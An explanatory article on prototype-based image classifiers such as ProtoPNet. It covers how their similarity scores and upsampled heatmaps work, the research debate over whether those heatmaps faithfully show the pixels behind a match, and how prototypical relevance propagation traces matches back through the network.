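# Prototypical relevance propagation and the debate over "this looks like that" explanations

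## How a prototype network classifies an image and explains the result

A prototype network is an image classifier that compares parts of a new picture with parts of pictures from its training data, and adds up the similarities to choose a class. These comparisons also serve as its explanation, in the form "this looks like that". If the network calls a bird a woodpecker, for example, the user sees a crop of the bird's head beside a crop of a woodpecker's head from the training set, with a score for how closely they match. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) introduced prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which traces each match back through the network to the pixels that produced it, because the pictures that usually accompany a match are coarse and can highlight the wrong place. Other researchers have questioned whether the paired parts look alike, and whether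 the matches account for the decision.

Most of the debate concerns one model, ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (preprint 2018, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019). An earlier model from the same Duke University group, described in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017), compared whole images with learned prototypes and used a decoder, a second network that turns vectors back into pictures, to display those prototypes. According to Chen and colleagues, the decoder failed to produce realistic images when the training data were natural photographs. ProtoPNet has no decoder and compares parts of images rather than whole ones.

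Both are self-explaining models, designed so that the quantities they use to classify an image also serve as the explanation. The usual alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after the model is trained. A typical example is a saliency map, an overlay that colours the pixels the procedure rates as important. Li and colleagues objected that post-hoc procedures can easily produce several convincing but conflicting explanations of the same classification, none of them correct. Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of both Duke papers, has argued for models that are interpretable from the start.

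### From photograph to species

Researchers usually test prototype networks on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird photographs. It contains 11,788 images of 200 species (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*). Chen and colleagues cropped each photograph to the bird and resized it to 224 by 224 pixels. One of their worked examples is a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker.

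The photograph first enters the backbone, the deep network that turns an image into a coarse grid of feature vectors. Chen and colleagues took the convolutional layers of standard image classifiers (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet), pretrained on the large ImageNet photo collection, and added two small layers that set the length of the vectors. The output is a 7 by 7 grid in which each of the 49 positions holds a latent patch, a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers between 0 and 1. If the photograph were divided evenly among the positions, each would cover a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but the pixels that influence a latent patch usually extend far beyond that square.

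The network also stores 2,000 prototypes, 10 for each species. A prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent patch, and by the end of training it equals a latent patch of one particular training photograph. For every prototype and every one of the 49 latent patches, the prototype layer computes the squared distance d²: it subtracts one vector from the other number by number, squares the differences and sums them. Then it converts distance into similarity:

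similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is the natural one, and ε is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. Gautam and colleagues give its value as 0.0001. Three values show how the formula behaves:

- At d² = 0 the two vectors coincide, the fraction is 1/0.0001 = 10,000, and the similarity is 9.21, the highest possible.
- At d² = 0.1 the fraction is 1.1/0.1001, or about 10.99, and the similarity is 2.40.
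- At d² = 1 the fraction is 2/1.0001, and the similarity is 0.69.

So the curve is very steep near zero and almost flat further out. Similarity falls by 6.81 points as the squared distance rises from 0 to 0.1, but by only another 1.70 as it rises from 0.1 to 1. In a vector of 128 numbers, a squared distance of 0.1 corresponds to a typical difference of less than 0.03 per number, so a high similarity means that two vectors nearly coincide.

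Comparing one prototype with all 49 latent patches gives a similarity map, a 7 by 7 grid of values. The network keeps only the largest value from each map as that prototype's similarity score. For the woodpecker, a prototype from the head of a training woodpecker matched best over the test bird's head, with a score of 6.499, and a wing prototype matched best over the bird's wing, with 4.392. With ε at 0.0001, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012. The score does not record where in the image the match occurred or how many patches matched, so a prototype that matches strongly in one place scores the same as one that matches equally strongly in five.

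For each of the 200 species, a linear layer multiplies the 2,000 scores by weights and sums the products into a raw total, called a logit. If the weights on the head and wing prototypes were both 1, these two matches would add 10.891 points to the woodpecker's total. A final step, the softmax, rescales the 200 totals into probabilities, and the network predicts the species with the highest total. Chen and colleagues compare this to a scoring sheet, which is fair because anyone with a calculator could reproduce the classification from the similarity scores onward.

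The network calculates scores for rival species in the same way. In another example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow. The squared distance to the Brewer's sparrow prototype was about sixteen times as large (0.31 versus 0.019), but the score was a little over a third as high.

Later researchers have treated the similarity formula as replaceable. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) defines a ProtoPNet by its backbone, a prototype layer that takes a maximum, and a fully connected last layer, but does not specify the similarity measure. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues replaced the distance with the angle between the two vectors. They report that this made the original ProtoPNet much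 less sensitive to training settings, a sensitivity that had made such networks hard to train.

### Training, and how a vector comes to stand for a picture

ProtoPNet is trained on photographs labeled with the species name but not with parts such as the head or wing. It has to learn those parts over three stages of training.

Training opens with the backbone and the prototypes together, while the weights of the last layer stay fixed. Each prototype has a weight of 1 towards its own species and −0.5 towards every other, so a close match with a woodpecker prototype raises the woodpecker's total and lowers the other 199. The quantity to minimise is

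cross-entropy + λ₁ · cluster loss + λ₂ · separation loss

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Cross-entropy is the standard penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. To compute the cluster loss, one finds for each training image the smallest squared distance between any of its latent patches and any prototype of its own species, and averages over the images. Minimising it pulls at least one patch of every woodpecker photograph towards some woodpecker prototype. The separation loss is the same average computed with prototypes of all the other species, with a minus sign in front, so minimising it pushes the patches away from foreign prototypes. A prototype that responded to something common to many birds would do badly on both the separation loss and the cross-entropy, and in this way training favours features that distinguish a species.

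At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers learned by gradient descent, with no corresponding photograph to show a user. Prototype projection links each prototype to a photograph. It searches the latent patches of all training images of the same species and overwrites the prototype with the nearest one. The prototype is now identical to the vector that the backbone computes at one grid position of one photograph, so the photograph can represent it. In the code package *ProtoPNet*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, projection searches only the plain cropped photographs, not the altered copies used in the rest of training, so the user sees a genuine photograph. Projection establishes the photograph and the position in a 7 by 7 grid with certainty, but which pixels belong to that position is a further inference.

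Overwriting 2,000 vectors could damage the classifier, but Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the harm. It assumes, among other things, that no prototype moves far relative to its distance from the image's nearest latent patch, that this patch remains the nearest after the move, and that the weights towards foreign species are zero. Under these conditions, the correct species' total falls by at most m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and no other total rises by more than that. Here m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much movement the conditions allow. A correct prediction stays the same if the two highest totals are at least twice this bound apart. For 10 prototypes per class, twice the bound is between 13.9 and 16.2 points, on a scale where 10 perfect matches with weights of 1 would total 92. The guarantee therefore covers only classifications with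 a wide margin. In practice, the cluster loss gives more protection, because it keeps prototypes near real patches before they are overwritten.

The last stage retrains only the linear layer and keeps the backbone and prototypes frozen. It minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of the weights between prototypes and species other than their own, which drives those weights from −0.5 towards zero. The total for a species then comes almost entirely from matches with its own prototypes. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid reasoning by exclusion, in which the network assigns a bird to one species because it does not resemble another. The stages can repeat. In their experiments, Gautam and colleagues projected the prototypes every 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and then trained the last layer for 20 epochs.

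Some prototypes end up representing background. Chen and colleagues noticed that the training patches nearest to such a prototype tend to come from several species, and used this to delete background prototypes automatically. Schlinge and colleagues describe the deletion as a separate step after training, and point out that background prototypes contradict the aim of learning parts of the object.

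### How a match becomes a picture

The classifier needs only the similarity scores, but ProtoPNet also turns the similarity map into an overlay for the user to see. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) restates the procedure. The program takes the 7 by 7 similarity map from before the maximum is computed and enlarges it to 224 by 224 by bicubic interpolation, which fills the gaps between the 49 values with a smooth surface. (Gautam and colleagues describe the interpolation as bilinear, a simpler variant.) The enlarged map, laid over the photograph in colours, is the upsampled heatmap. To make the crop, the program keeps the pixels of the enlarged map at or above the 95th percentile and draws the smallest rectangle that contains them all.

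For each match, the user sees a crop from a training photograph, the test photograph with a rectangle on it, a heatmap, a similarity score and a weight. The program makes the training crop in the same way, by running the source photograph through the trained network and enlarging the map for the prototype that came from that photograph.

The size of the rectangle depends heavily on the drawing rule. Five per cent of the image is about 2,500 pixels, the area of roughly two and a half grid squares. Every similarity map has a top five per cent, so the rule produces a rectangle whether the best match scores 6 or 0.6. If high values occur in two distant corners, the smallest rectangle around them covers much of the picture. Carmichael and colleagues warn that smooth interpolation leads non-experts to believe that each pixel has its own estimated value, when the original grid has only 49 values.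 The procedure also assumes that a position in the grid corresponds to the same relative position in the photograph, which they call dubious.

### What Chen and colleagues claimed

Chen and colleagues made claims about both accuracy and explanation. They compared the accuracy of ProtoPNet on six backbones with that of ordinary classifiers that had the same backbone and training images but no prototype layer. The figures are percentages of cropped CUB-200-2011 test images that each model classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

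| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Same backbone without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

The prototype layer improved the accuracy of the two VGG networks and lowered that of the others by between 0.3 and 3.5 percentage points. Adding together the totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best models of the time that used cropped images, but required 30 prototypes per species instead of the 10 in a single network. On uncropped photographs, three networks reached 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% separately and 80.8% together. These numbers may be slightly too high because, as Carmichael and colleagues point out, ProtoPNet and its successors monitored training with the test images instead of a separate validation set. *This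 Looks Better than That* (2024) has since reported a new best accuracy on the bird data for models of this kind, achieved by automatically tuning the settings of the original ProtoPNet and switching to an angular measure of similarity. A heavy loss of accuracy is not the main complaint about prototype networks.

Chen and colleagues made bolder claims about explanation, writing that their network has "a transparent reasoning process when making predictions", that this process resembles how ornithologists and physicians explain their own judgements, and that it offers a level of interpretability other interpretable deep models lack. They contrasted it with post-hoc visualisation, which in their view does not explain how a network decides. A saliency map or an attention model can at most show which region is important. ProtoPNet also shows a known case that the region is supposed to resemble.

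The evidence for this was mostly pictures. The main text shows the prototypes nearest to a Florida jay (all wings) and a cardinal (all heads). It also shows the image patches nearest to three prototypes: albatross heads, yellow wing stripes on warblers, and the feet of a gull. Chen and colleagues say that such consistency is general, but they chose not to quantify interpretability because the existing dataset for measuring it did not suit fine distinctions between species. The pictures could not have settled the question either, because Chen and colleagues made all of them with the upsampled heatmap, whose accuracy is disputed.

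### Three claims in one phrase

"This looks like that," applied to the woodpecker's head and its score of 6.499, combines three claims, each of which can be false while the others are true.

The location claim is that the pixels inside the rectangle produced the score of 6.499. The likeness claim is that the two parts look alike. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) gives a strict version of this claim, in which two image patches look similar to a ProtoPNet if and only if they look similar to a human. The decision claim is that the match accounts for the class, so the network classified the bird as a red-bellied woodpecker because of its head and its wing.

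The architecture supports these claims to very different degrees. It supports the decision claim directly, because the total is by construction a weighted sum of similarity scores and nothing else. The value of that explanation depends on what the scores measure. The likeness claim rests on a short distance between two vectors, in a space that was trained to separate species without using human judgements of resemblance. The location claim rests on a position in the grid. Chen and colleagues connect the vectors to the photograph in one sentence, where they write that a latent patch close to the prototype "in turn means" that some patch of the input image contains a similar concept. Most of the later criticism concerns that inference.

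Some of the three claims can be true when others are false. Suppose that the network had really matched a branch beside the woodpecker's head with a branch in the training photograph, but the rectangles in both pictures had landed on the heads. The user would see two very similar heads and a correct species name, and would have no reason for suspicion. Yet the location claim would be false. The heads would look alike but would have played no role in the comparison, and the branches that the network did compare might or might not look alike. The decision claim would be true in a limited sense, because the score would still have raised the woodpecker's total, but a user who concluded that the network recognises woodpeckers by their heads would be mistaken. A person can check only the likeness claim by looking, and only if the crops show what the network compared.

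### Faithfulness and plausibility

The invented user received an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers on language models to distinguish the two, and their reasons also apply to images. They imagine a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

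An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

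A heatmap is faithful if it highlights the parts of the image that the network relies on. If a network identifies a bird from the sky behind it, a faithful heatmap highlights the sky, even though one that highlighted the bird's head would look more plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Tests have to work on the model instead, for example by erasing the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and measuring whether the output changes. Such tests are indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rest on different assumptions and can reach conclusions that vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness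 is probably unattainable, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information, and they would rather grade explanations than pass or fail them.

They hold self-explaining models to the same tests as post-hoc methods, writing that "inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise". Some parts of ProtoPNet's explanation need this testing more than others. The similarity scores and weights come directly from the computation that chose the species, but the heatmap and crop come from an enlargement that plays no part in the classification.

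## Why the enlarged similarity map can point to the wrong pixels

The upsampled heatmap depends on the assumption that each value in the similarity map corresponds to the same relative position in the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues did not justify this assumption, and that most papers on ProtoPNet's successors do not discuss it. The assumption spread with ProtoPNet's code, which the later models ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet all inherited, according to Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*.

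Nothing in ProtoPNet's training rewards the network for keeping latent patches in place, so any agreement between the grid and the photograph has to come from the structure of the backbone. The similarity scores and training losses use only the closest match, regardless of its position in the grid. Carmichael and colleagues give the example of transposing the grid, which swaps its rows and columns. All similarity scores and classifications would stay the same, but a match that appeared at the top right of the photograph would move to the bottom left.

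### How much of the photograph one latent patch can depend on

A convolutional layer computes each of its outputs from a small window of the layer below, typically 3 by 3 positions. In a stack of such layers the windows add up. The receptive field of a latent patch is the set of all input pixels that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate its width by working backwards from the output. If the patch depends on r neighbouring positions in a layer's output, it depends on

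s · r + (k − s)

positions in that layer's input. Here k is the width of the window, and s is the stride, the number of positions the window moves between one output and the next.

VGG-16, one of ProtoPNet's backbones, has 13 convolutional layers with k = 3 and s = 1, and five pooling layers with k = s = 2, which shrink the grid. Counting back from one latent patch, each convolution adds 2 to the width of the receptive field and each pooling layer doubles it. Through each pooling layer and block of convolutions, the width grows from 1 to 2, 8, 16, 22, 44, 50, 100, 104, 208 and finally 212 pixels, out of the photograph's 224. A patch in the middle of the grid can therefore depend on 90% of the photograph, and a corner patch, whose field runs off the edge, on 30%. The average over all 49 patches is 52.5%, the same figure Carmichael and colleagues report for this backbone.

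Other backbones have larger receptive fields. Carmichael and colleagues report that, in ProtoPNet and its successors, the field covers on average about 70% of the image for VGG-19 and 100% for the ResNets and DenseNets. In their software library's documentation, Araujo and colleagues list a width of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152, which is several times the width of the photograph. In these networks each of the 49 similarities can depend on every pixel, yet the program draws a box around the top 5% of values in the enlarged map. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's code computes the receptive field but never uses it.

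### A pixel in one corner, a heatmap in the other

Even when the receptive field is large, the most influential pixels can lie under the heatmap's coloured area. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove in *Keep the Faith* that these pixels can also lie outside it, using a network small enough to compute by hand. The network has two convolutional layers, each with one 3 by 3 kernel, the grid of weights that a layer applies to each window of its input. In both kernels the top-left weight is 1 and the other eight are 0, so each layer copies the value at the top left of its window. The input is a 3 by 3 image with a 1 in the top-left pixel and zeros elsewhere.

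1. The first layer surrounds the image with a border of zeros, one pixel wide, and moves its window one pixel at a time. When the window sits over the middle of the image, its top-left corner lies on the image's top-left pixel, so the middle output is 1. The other eight outputs are 0. The signal has moved one step down and one step to the right.
2. The second layer adds a border in the same way but moves its window two positions at a time, which leaves room for only four windows and gives a 2 by 2 output. The bottom-right window has its top-left corner on the middle of the grid and copies the 1. The other three windows have their top-left corners on the border and copy zeros.

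```
  image        after layer 1     after layer 2
  1 0 0            0 0 0              0 0
  0 0 0            0 1 0              0 1
  0 0 0            0 0 0
```

If ProtoPNet's program enlarged the final grid to the size of the image, it would colour the bottom-right corner. But only the top-left of the nine pixels affects any of the four outputs. Wolf and colleagues treat this as a violation of one of several formal axioms for explanations, that an input with no influence should get no credit.

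The proof rules out any general guarantee for upsampling, but it does not show how far a trained bird classifier displaces its signals, since Wolf and colleagues chose the weights by hand to produce the shift. In a real backbone, a kernel of this kind would move a signal further than the toy example suggests, because one step in a late layer covers many pixels. In the last three convolutions of VGG-16, each step spans 16 pixels of the photograph, so three such kernels in a row would move a signal 48 pixels down and 48 to the right, or one and a half squares of the final grid in each direction.

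### Coarse is not the same as misplaced

Critics of the heatmap often conflate two faults. The first is coarse resolution. A latent patch depends on a much larger area than the box around it, so the picture looks more exact than it is. The second is wrong position, which means the pixels that produced the match are somewhere else. A larger box or a blurrier heatmap would fix the first fault, though it would give the user less information. It wouldn't fix the second unless it covered most of the photograph.

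The formulas of Araujo and colleagues also give the centre of each receptive field, so we can check position separately from size. In VGG-16, the 49 centres fall exactly in the middle of the 49 squares. In ResNet-50, according to the library's figures, the centre of the top-left field is at pixel 2 in each direction, while the middle of its square lies between pixels 15 and 16. All the other fields are off by the same amount, about 14 pixels up and 14 to the left, which is less than half the width of a square. By this measure, VGG-16 has only the first fault, while ResNet-50 also has a mild form of the second.

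But the pixels that most influence an output may be far from the centre of its receptive field. In the network of Wolf and colleagues, the receptive field of the bottom-right output covers the whole image and is centred on the bottom-right pixel, where the heatmap points. The network's weights make the pixel in the opposite corner the only one that matters, so geometry alone cannot show where a match came from.

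Even if the grid and photograph lined up perfectly, the heatmap would not match what the classifier uses, because it displays all 49 similarities and the classifier uses only the largest. Suppose a wing prototype scores 4.39 over a bird's left wing and 4.30 over its right wing. Both wings light up, but the right one adds nothing to the species' total. ProtoTree, a related model that replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree, handles this better. According to Xu-Darme and colleagues, its program sets every similarity except the highest to zero before enlarging the map. The program still places the remaining patch at the same relative position in the photograph, so it also assumes that the grid and photograph line up.

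### Changing only what lies outside the box

How much do trained networks depend on pixels outside the highlighted region? Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured this for four prototype networks. They define the spatial misalignment of an explanation as

Δ = max ‖ sim(p, f(x)) − sim(p, f(x̄)) ‖

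where f(x) is the grid of latent patches for photograph x, and sim(p, f(x)) is its similarity map for prototype p. The maximum runs over every altered photograph x̄ that differs from x only outside the highlighted region. If Δ is zero, nothing outside that region affects the map. Sacha and colleagues highlight the top 10% of pixels, whereas ProtoPNet highlights the top 5%, so they protect a larger area from tampering than a ProtoPNet user would see in the box. This makes their test somewhat milder.

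Nobody can try every altered photograph, so the benchmark searches for a damaging one. For each test image, Sacha and colleagues took the prototype with the highest score and drew the smallest rectangle around its highlighted pixels. They then used projected gradient descent, a standard way of making adversarial examples (inputs altered on purpose to make a network fail). At each of 40 steps the procedure works out which small change to each pixel would lower the prototype's score, and applies it only outside the rectangle. No pixel value may change by more than 0.01 in one step or by more than 0.4 in total. Afterwards they compared the original and altered photographs on four measures:

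- Location change is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new rectangles, where overlap means their shared area divided by the area they cover together. At 0% the rectangle has not changed, and at 100% the two do not touch.
- Activation change is the fall in the prototype's score as a percentage of the original score.
- Rank change is the number of additional prototypes from wrong species that now score higher than the chosen prototype.
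- Accuracy change is the loss in classification accuracy, in percentage points.

The table shows results on CUB-200-2011 for the original versions of the networks, averaged over three training runs. TesNet measures similarity by projecting a latent patch onto a prototype rather than by distance, and ProtoPool lets species share prototypes.

| Network | Backbone | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy before and after (%) | Points lost |
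|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 → 68.2 | 8.2 |
| TesNet | ResNet-34 | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 → 75.8 | 5.8 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-34 | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 → 76.0 | 4.8 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-34 | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 → 70.4 | 12.1 |
| ProtoPNet | VGG-16 | 17.9 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 71.0 → 64.9 | 6.1 |
| TesNet | VGG-16 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 79.3 → 72.6 | 6.7 |

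(For ProtoPNet on VGG-16, Sacha and colleagues print a loss of 4.8 points, which does not match their own accuracies. The table gives the difference between those.)

None of the six is aligned. In ProtoPNet with ResNet-34, changes outside the rectangle removed almost a quarter of the best prototype's score, and on average more than 13 prototypes of wrong species overtook it. The rectangle moved less. If it kept its size and slid sideways, a location change of 24% would correspond to a slide of about 14% of its width, although it could have moved much further than this average in a few images. Accuracy also fell, even though the procedure attacked a single prototype and not the classification. ProtoPNet did no better on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photographs, where its activation change was 28.4% and its accuracy fell from 88.1% to 78.1%.

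The activation column does not rank the networks fairly, because they convert distance into similarity differently. ProtoPNet gives the woodpecker's head a score of 6.499 at a squared distance of about 0.0014. A fall of 23.7% would bring the score to 4.96, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.007. In ProtoTree, which computes similarity as e to the power of minus the squared distance, the same movement of the latent patch would lower the similarity by only 0.6%. ProtoPNet's steep logarithm thus magnifies small disturbances in the matches that count most. The conversion does not affect ranks, and ProtoTree's rank change (12.7) is nearly as bad as ProtoPNet's (13.5).

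TesNet did well on both columns. When Sacha and colleagues retrained it without its distinctive loss terms, its activation change stayed low, at 1.6% to 2.2%. They suspect that its similarity measure is the main reason. They attribute the better results with VGG-16 to its narrower receptive field, which fits the calculation above. They also found that changes to training can reduce the misalignment considerably.

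The benchmark results are good evidence that the box leaves out pixels that matter, but much weaker evidence that it is in the wrong place, because the benchmark does not separate coarse resolution from wrong position. A network would fail if its heatmap lay in the wrong corner, but also if its heatmap had the right centre and its patches drew on a wide surrounding area. Location change does not separate the two either. It only compares the rectangle before tampering with the rectangle after it, and neither has to surround the pixels that produced the score.

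### Do adversarial changes exaggerate the problem?

A defender of the heatmap can object that ordinary photographs don't have backgrounds tuned over 40 steps to suppress one prototype. Image classifiers in general are vulnerable to such attacks, and the benchmark includes no ordinary classifier for comparison, so some of the lost accuracy may have little to do with prototypes. Sacha and colleagues chose adversarial changes because they could control which pixels changed and by how much, without altering the photograph too much. This suits their definition, which is based on the worst case. The search may miss the worst change, so the figures can understate Δ. They can still overstate the effect of ordinary changes, such as a different branch or a cloudier sky.

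Prototype regions are evidently fragile even under random noise, a less hostile test than an adversarial attack. Carmichael and colleagues collected results for stability, the percentage of cases in which a prototype's region contains the same labelled bird parts before and after random noise is added to the photograph. ProtoPNet scored 58.9%, ProtoPool 58.4%, TesNet 66.1% and ProtoTree 24.4%. However, the noise covers the whole photograph, including the part inside the region, so the figures do not show how much of the instability comes from distant pixels. Carmichael and colleagues also call the measure imperfect.

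The better argument for the defence is that pixels near the centre of a receptive field have more impact on the output, because more paths through the network lead from them to it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the effective receptive field as the region of pixels whose impact on an output is not negligible. They measure impact by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, and average it over many inputs.

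Their simplest case is a row of pixels and a stack of n layers, each of which adds up two neighbouring values. The number of paths from each pixel to the output is a binomial coefficient. With ten layers, the receptive field contains 11 pixels. The middle pixel has 252 paths to the output, each end pixel has one, and the middle five pixels account for 89% of all paths. As layers are added, this distribution approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the effective field occupies a shrinking fraction of the full one. Luo and colleagues checked this on artificial networks and found that the effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

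A latent patch can depend on the entire photograph, but *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) describes the theoretical receptive field as a maximum that is far from how networks behave in practice. If influence usually peaks near the centre of the field, a heatmap from VGG-16 will usually be in roughly the right place.

The box will still be too narrow. Luo and colleagues' variance formula gives a rough estimate for VGG-16 if we assume equal weights within each kernel, ignore the nonlinear steps and treat pooling as averaging. The bell curve then has a standard deviation of about 28 pixels, so the effective field, at two standard deviations on each side, is about 110 pixels wide. That is only half the full width of 212, but a square containing 5% of the photograph is just 50 pixels wide. Even if it were centred exactly, the square would contain only about 40% of the total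 influence. A trained network will deviate from these estimates, but its influence would have to be far more concentrated for the box to represent it accurately.

Training does not obviously push in that direction. Luo and colleagues report that, with commonly used starting weights, some networks begin with a small effective field that grows during training. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution* (2025), a study of simulated materials, describes convolutional networks as adapting their effective fields to the correlations in their data. Bird photographs contain many correlations between a species and its surroundings. Even a weak influence can affect ProtoPNet's similarity score, because the logarithm used to compute it is steep.

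The objection therefore holds against a literal reading of the benchmark, since 23.7% is not the share of a typical score that comes from outside the box. But the box is still too small, even for the effective receptive field. The effective field is an average over many inputs, so it shows the usual pattern of influence around a grid position. It cannot show which pixels produced a particular match, such as the woodpecker photograph's score of 6.499.

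## How prototypical relevance propagation traces a match back to pixels

Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) explains one match at a time. It starts from the match's similarity score, such as the woodpecker's 6.499, and works backwards through the network using the weights and intermediate values that produced it. Gautam and colleagues call this model-aware. They call upsampling model-agnostic, because two networks with completely different weights would get the same heatmap if they produced the same similarity map. PRP uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a post-hoc method that Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for ordinary classifiers, and adds a rule for the prototype layer.

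### Sharing out an output, layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among its input pixels. It starts with the output neuron's value and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to how much each one contributed. It then divides each neuron's share in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The share that a neuron or pixel receives is called its relevance.

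In most layers, a neuron j computes a weighted sum. An input i with value x_i and weight w_ij contributes z_ij = x_i · w_ij, and the contributions add up to z_j. If the neuron has relevance R_j, the basic rule, as the preprint by Gautam and colleagues gives it, passes this much to input i:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

An input that feeds several neurons receives something from each, and its relevance is the sum.

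Suppose three pixels have the values 1, 2 and 1. Neuron A adds the first two pixels and gets 3. Neuron B adds the second pixel and twice the third and gets 4. The output is 2A + B, which is 10.

1. Of the output's 10, A contributed 6 and B contributed 4, so these are their relevances.
2. One third of A's value came from the first pixel and two thirds from the second. They receive 2 and 4.
3. Half of B's value came from the second pixel and half from the third. They receive 2 each.

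The pixels end up with relevances of 2, 6 and 2, which again add up to 10. This property is called conservation, and it allows a reader to treat relevances as shares of the output, with the second pixel accounting for 60%. Conservation does not guarantee that the shares are right, since giving all 10 points to the first pixel would also conserve the total. Whether they are right depends on the rule for dividing the relevance.

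The same calculation finds the right pixel in the two-layer network described earlier, whose heatmap coloured the bottom-right corner although only the top-left pixel mattered. The bottom-right output of 1 came entirely from the middle of the layer below, so LRP assigns all the relevance to the middle. The middle value came entirely from the top-left pixel, so LRP then assigns all the relevance to that pixel. LRP can trace the signal back to its source because it uses the weights that shifted the signal.

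### What to do with negative contributions

The basic rule can produce very large relevances when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of 3, 2 and −4, their sum is 1, and the inputs get relevances of 3, 2 and −4. If the −4 is instead −4.9, the sum falls to 0.1 and the relevances become 30, 20 and −49. They still add up to 1, but values this large, multiplied over dozens of layers, would dominate the map.

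The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

This keeps the fraction finite at the cost of losing a little relevance. The αβ-rule instead adds up the positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i←j = (α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ + β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) · R_j

Here z_ij⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, z_j⁺ is the sum of all the positive contributions, and the terms with a minus sign do the same for negative ones. The constants must satisfy α + β = 1 and α ≥ 1, so β is zero or negative. Applied to the neuron with contributions of 3, 2 and −4, the rules give these relevances:

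| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing 2 | Input contributing −4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.1 | 2.73 | 1.82 | −3.64 | 0.91 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = −1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1 | 1 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

Gautam and colleagues use α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions. The resulting maps are stable and easy to read, but they don't show what reduced a neuron's activation.

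What an LRP map means depends on the rule used. Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that in networks built with ReLU, the common function that sets negative values to zero, the ε-rule gives the same result as multiplying each pixel's value by the gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in that pixel. With α = 1 and β = 0 this equivalence no longer holds, and the only justification for the map is the way LRP redistributes relevance from layer to layer.

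### The five steps of PRP

None of these rules fits the prototype layer, which computes a distance. A channel (one of the 128 numbers in a latent patch) adds to the distance when it differs from the prototype, so dividing the score by contributions to the distance would give the largest shares to the worst-matching channels. Gradients also fail, because similarity peaks when the patch and the prototype coincide, and the gradient at a peak is zero. A plain gradient map would therefore be blank on the training photograph that supplied the prototype, where the match is perfect.

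PRP therefore starts with three steps of its own, which Gautam and colleagues define for a single prototype, and then applies LRP. The running example for these steps has only three channels, whose squared differences from the prototype are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05. These add up to a squared distance of 0.1, and the similarity formula turns this into a score of 2.40.

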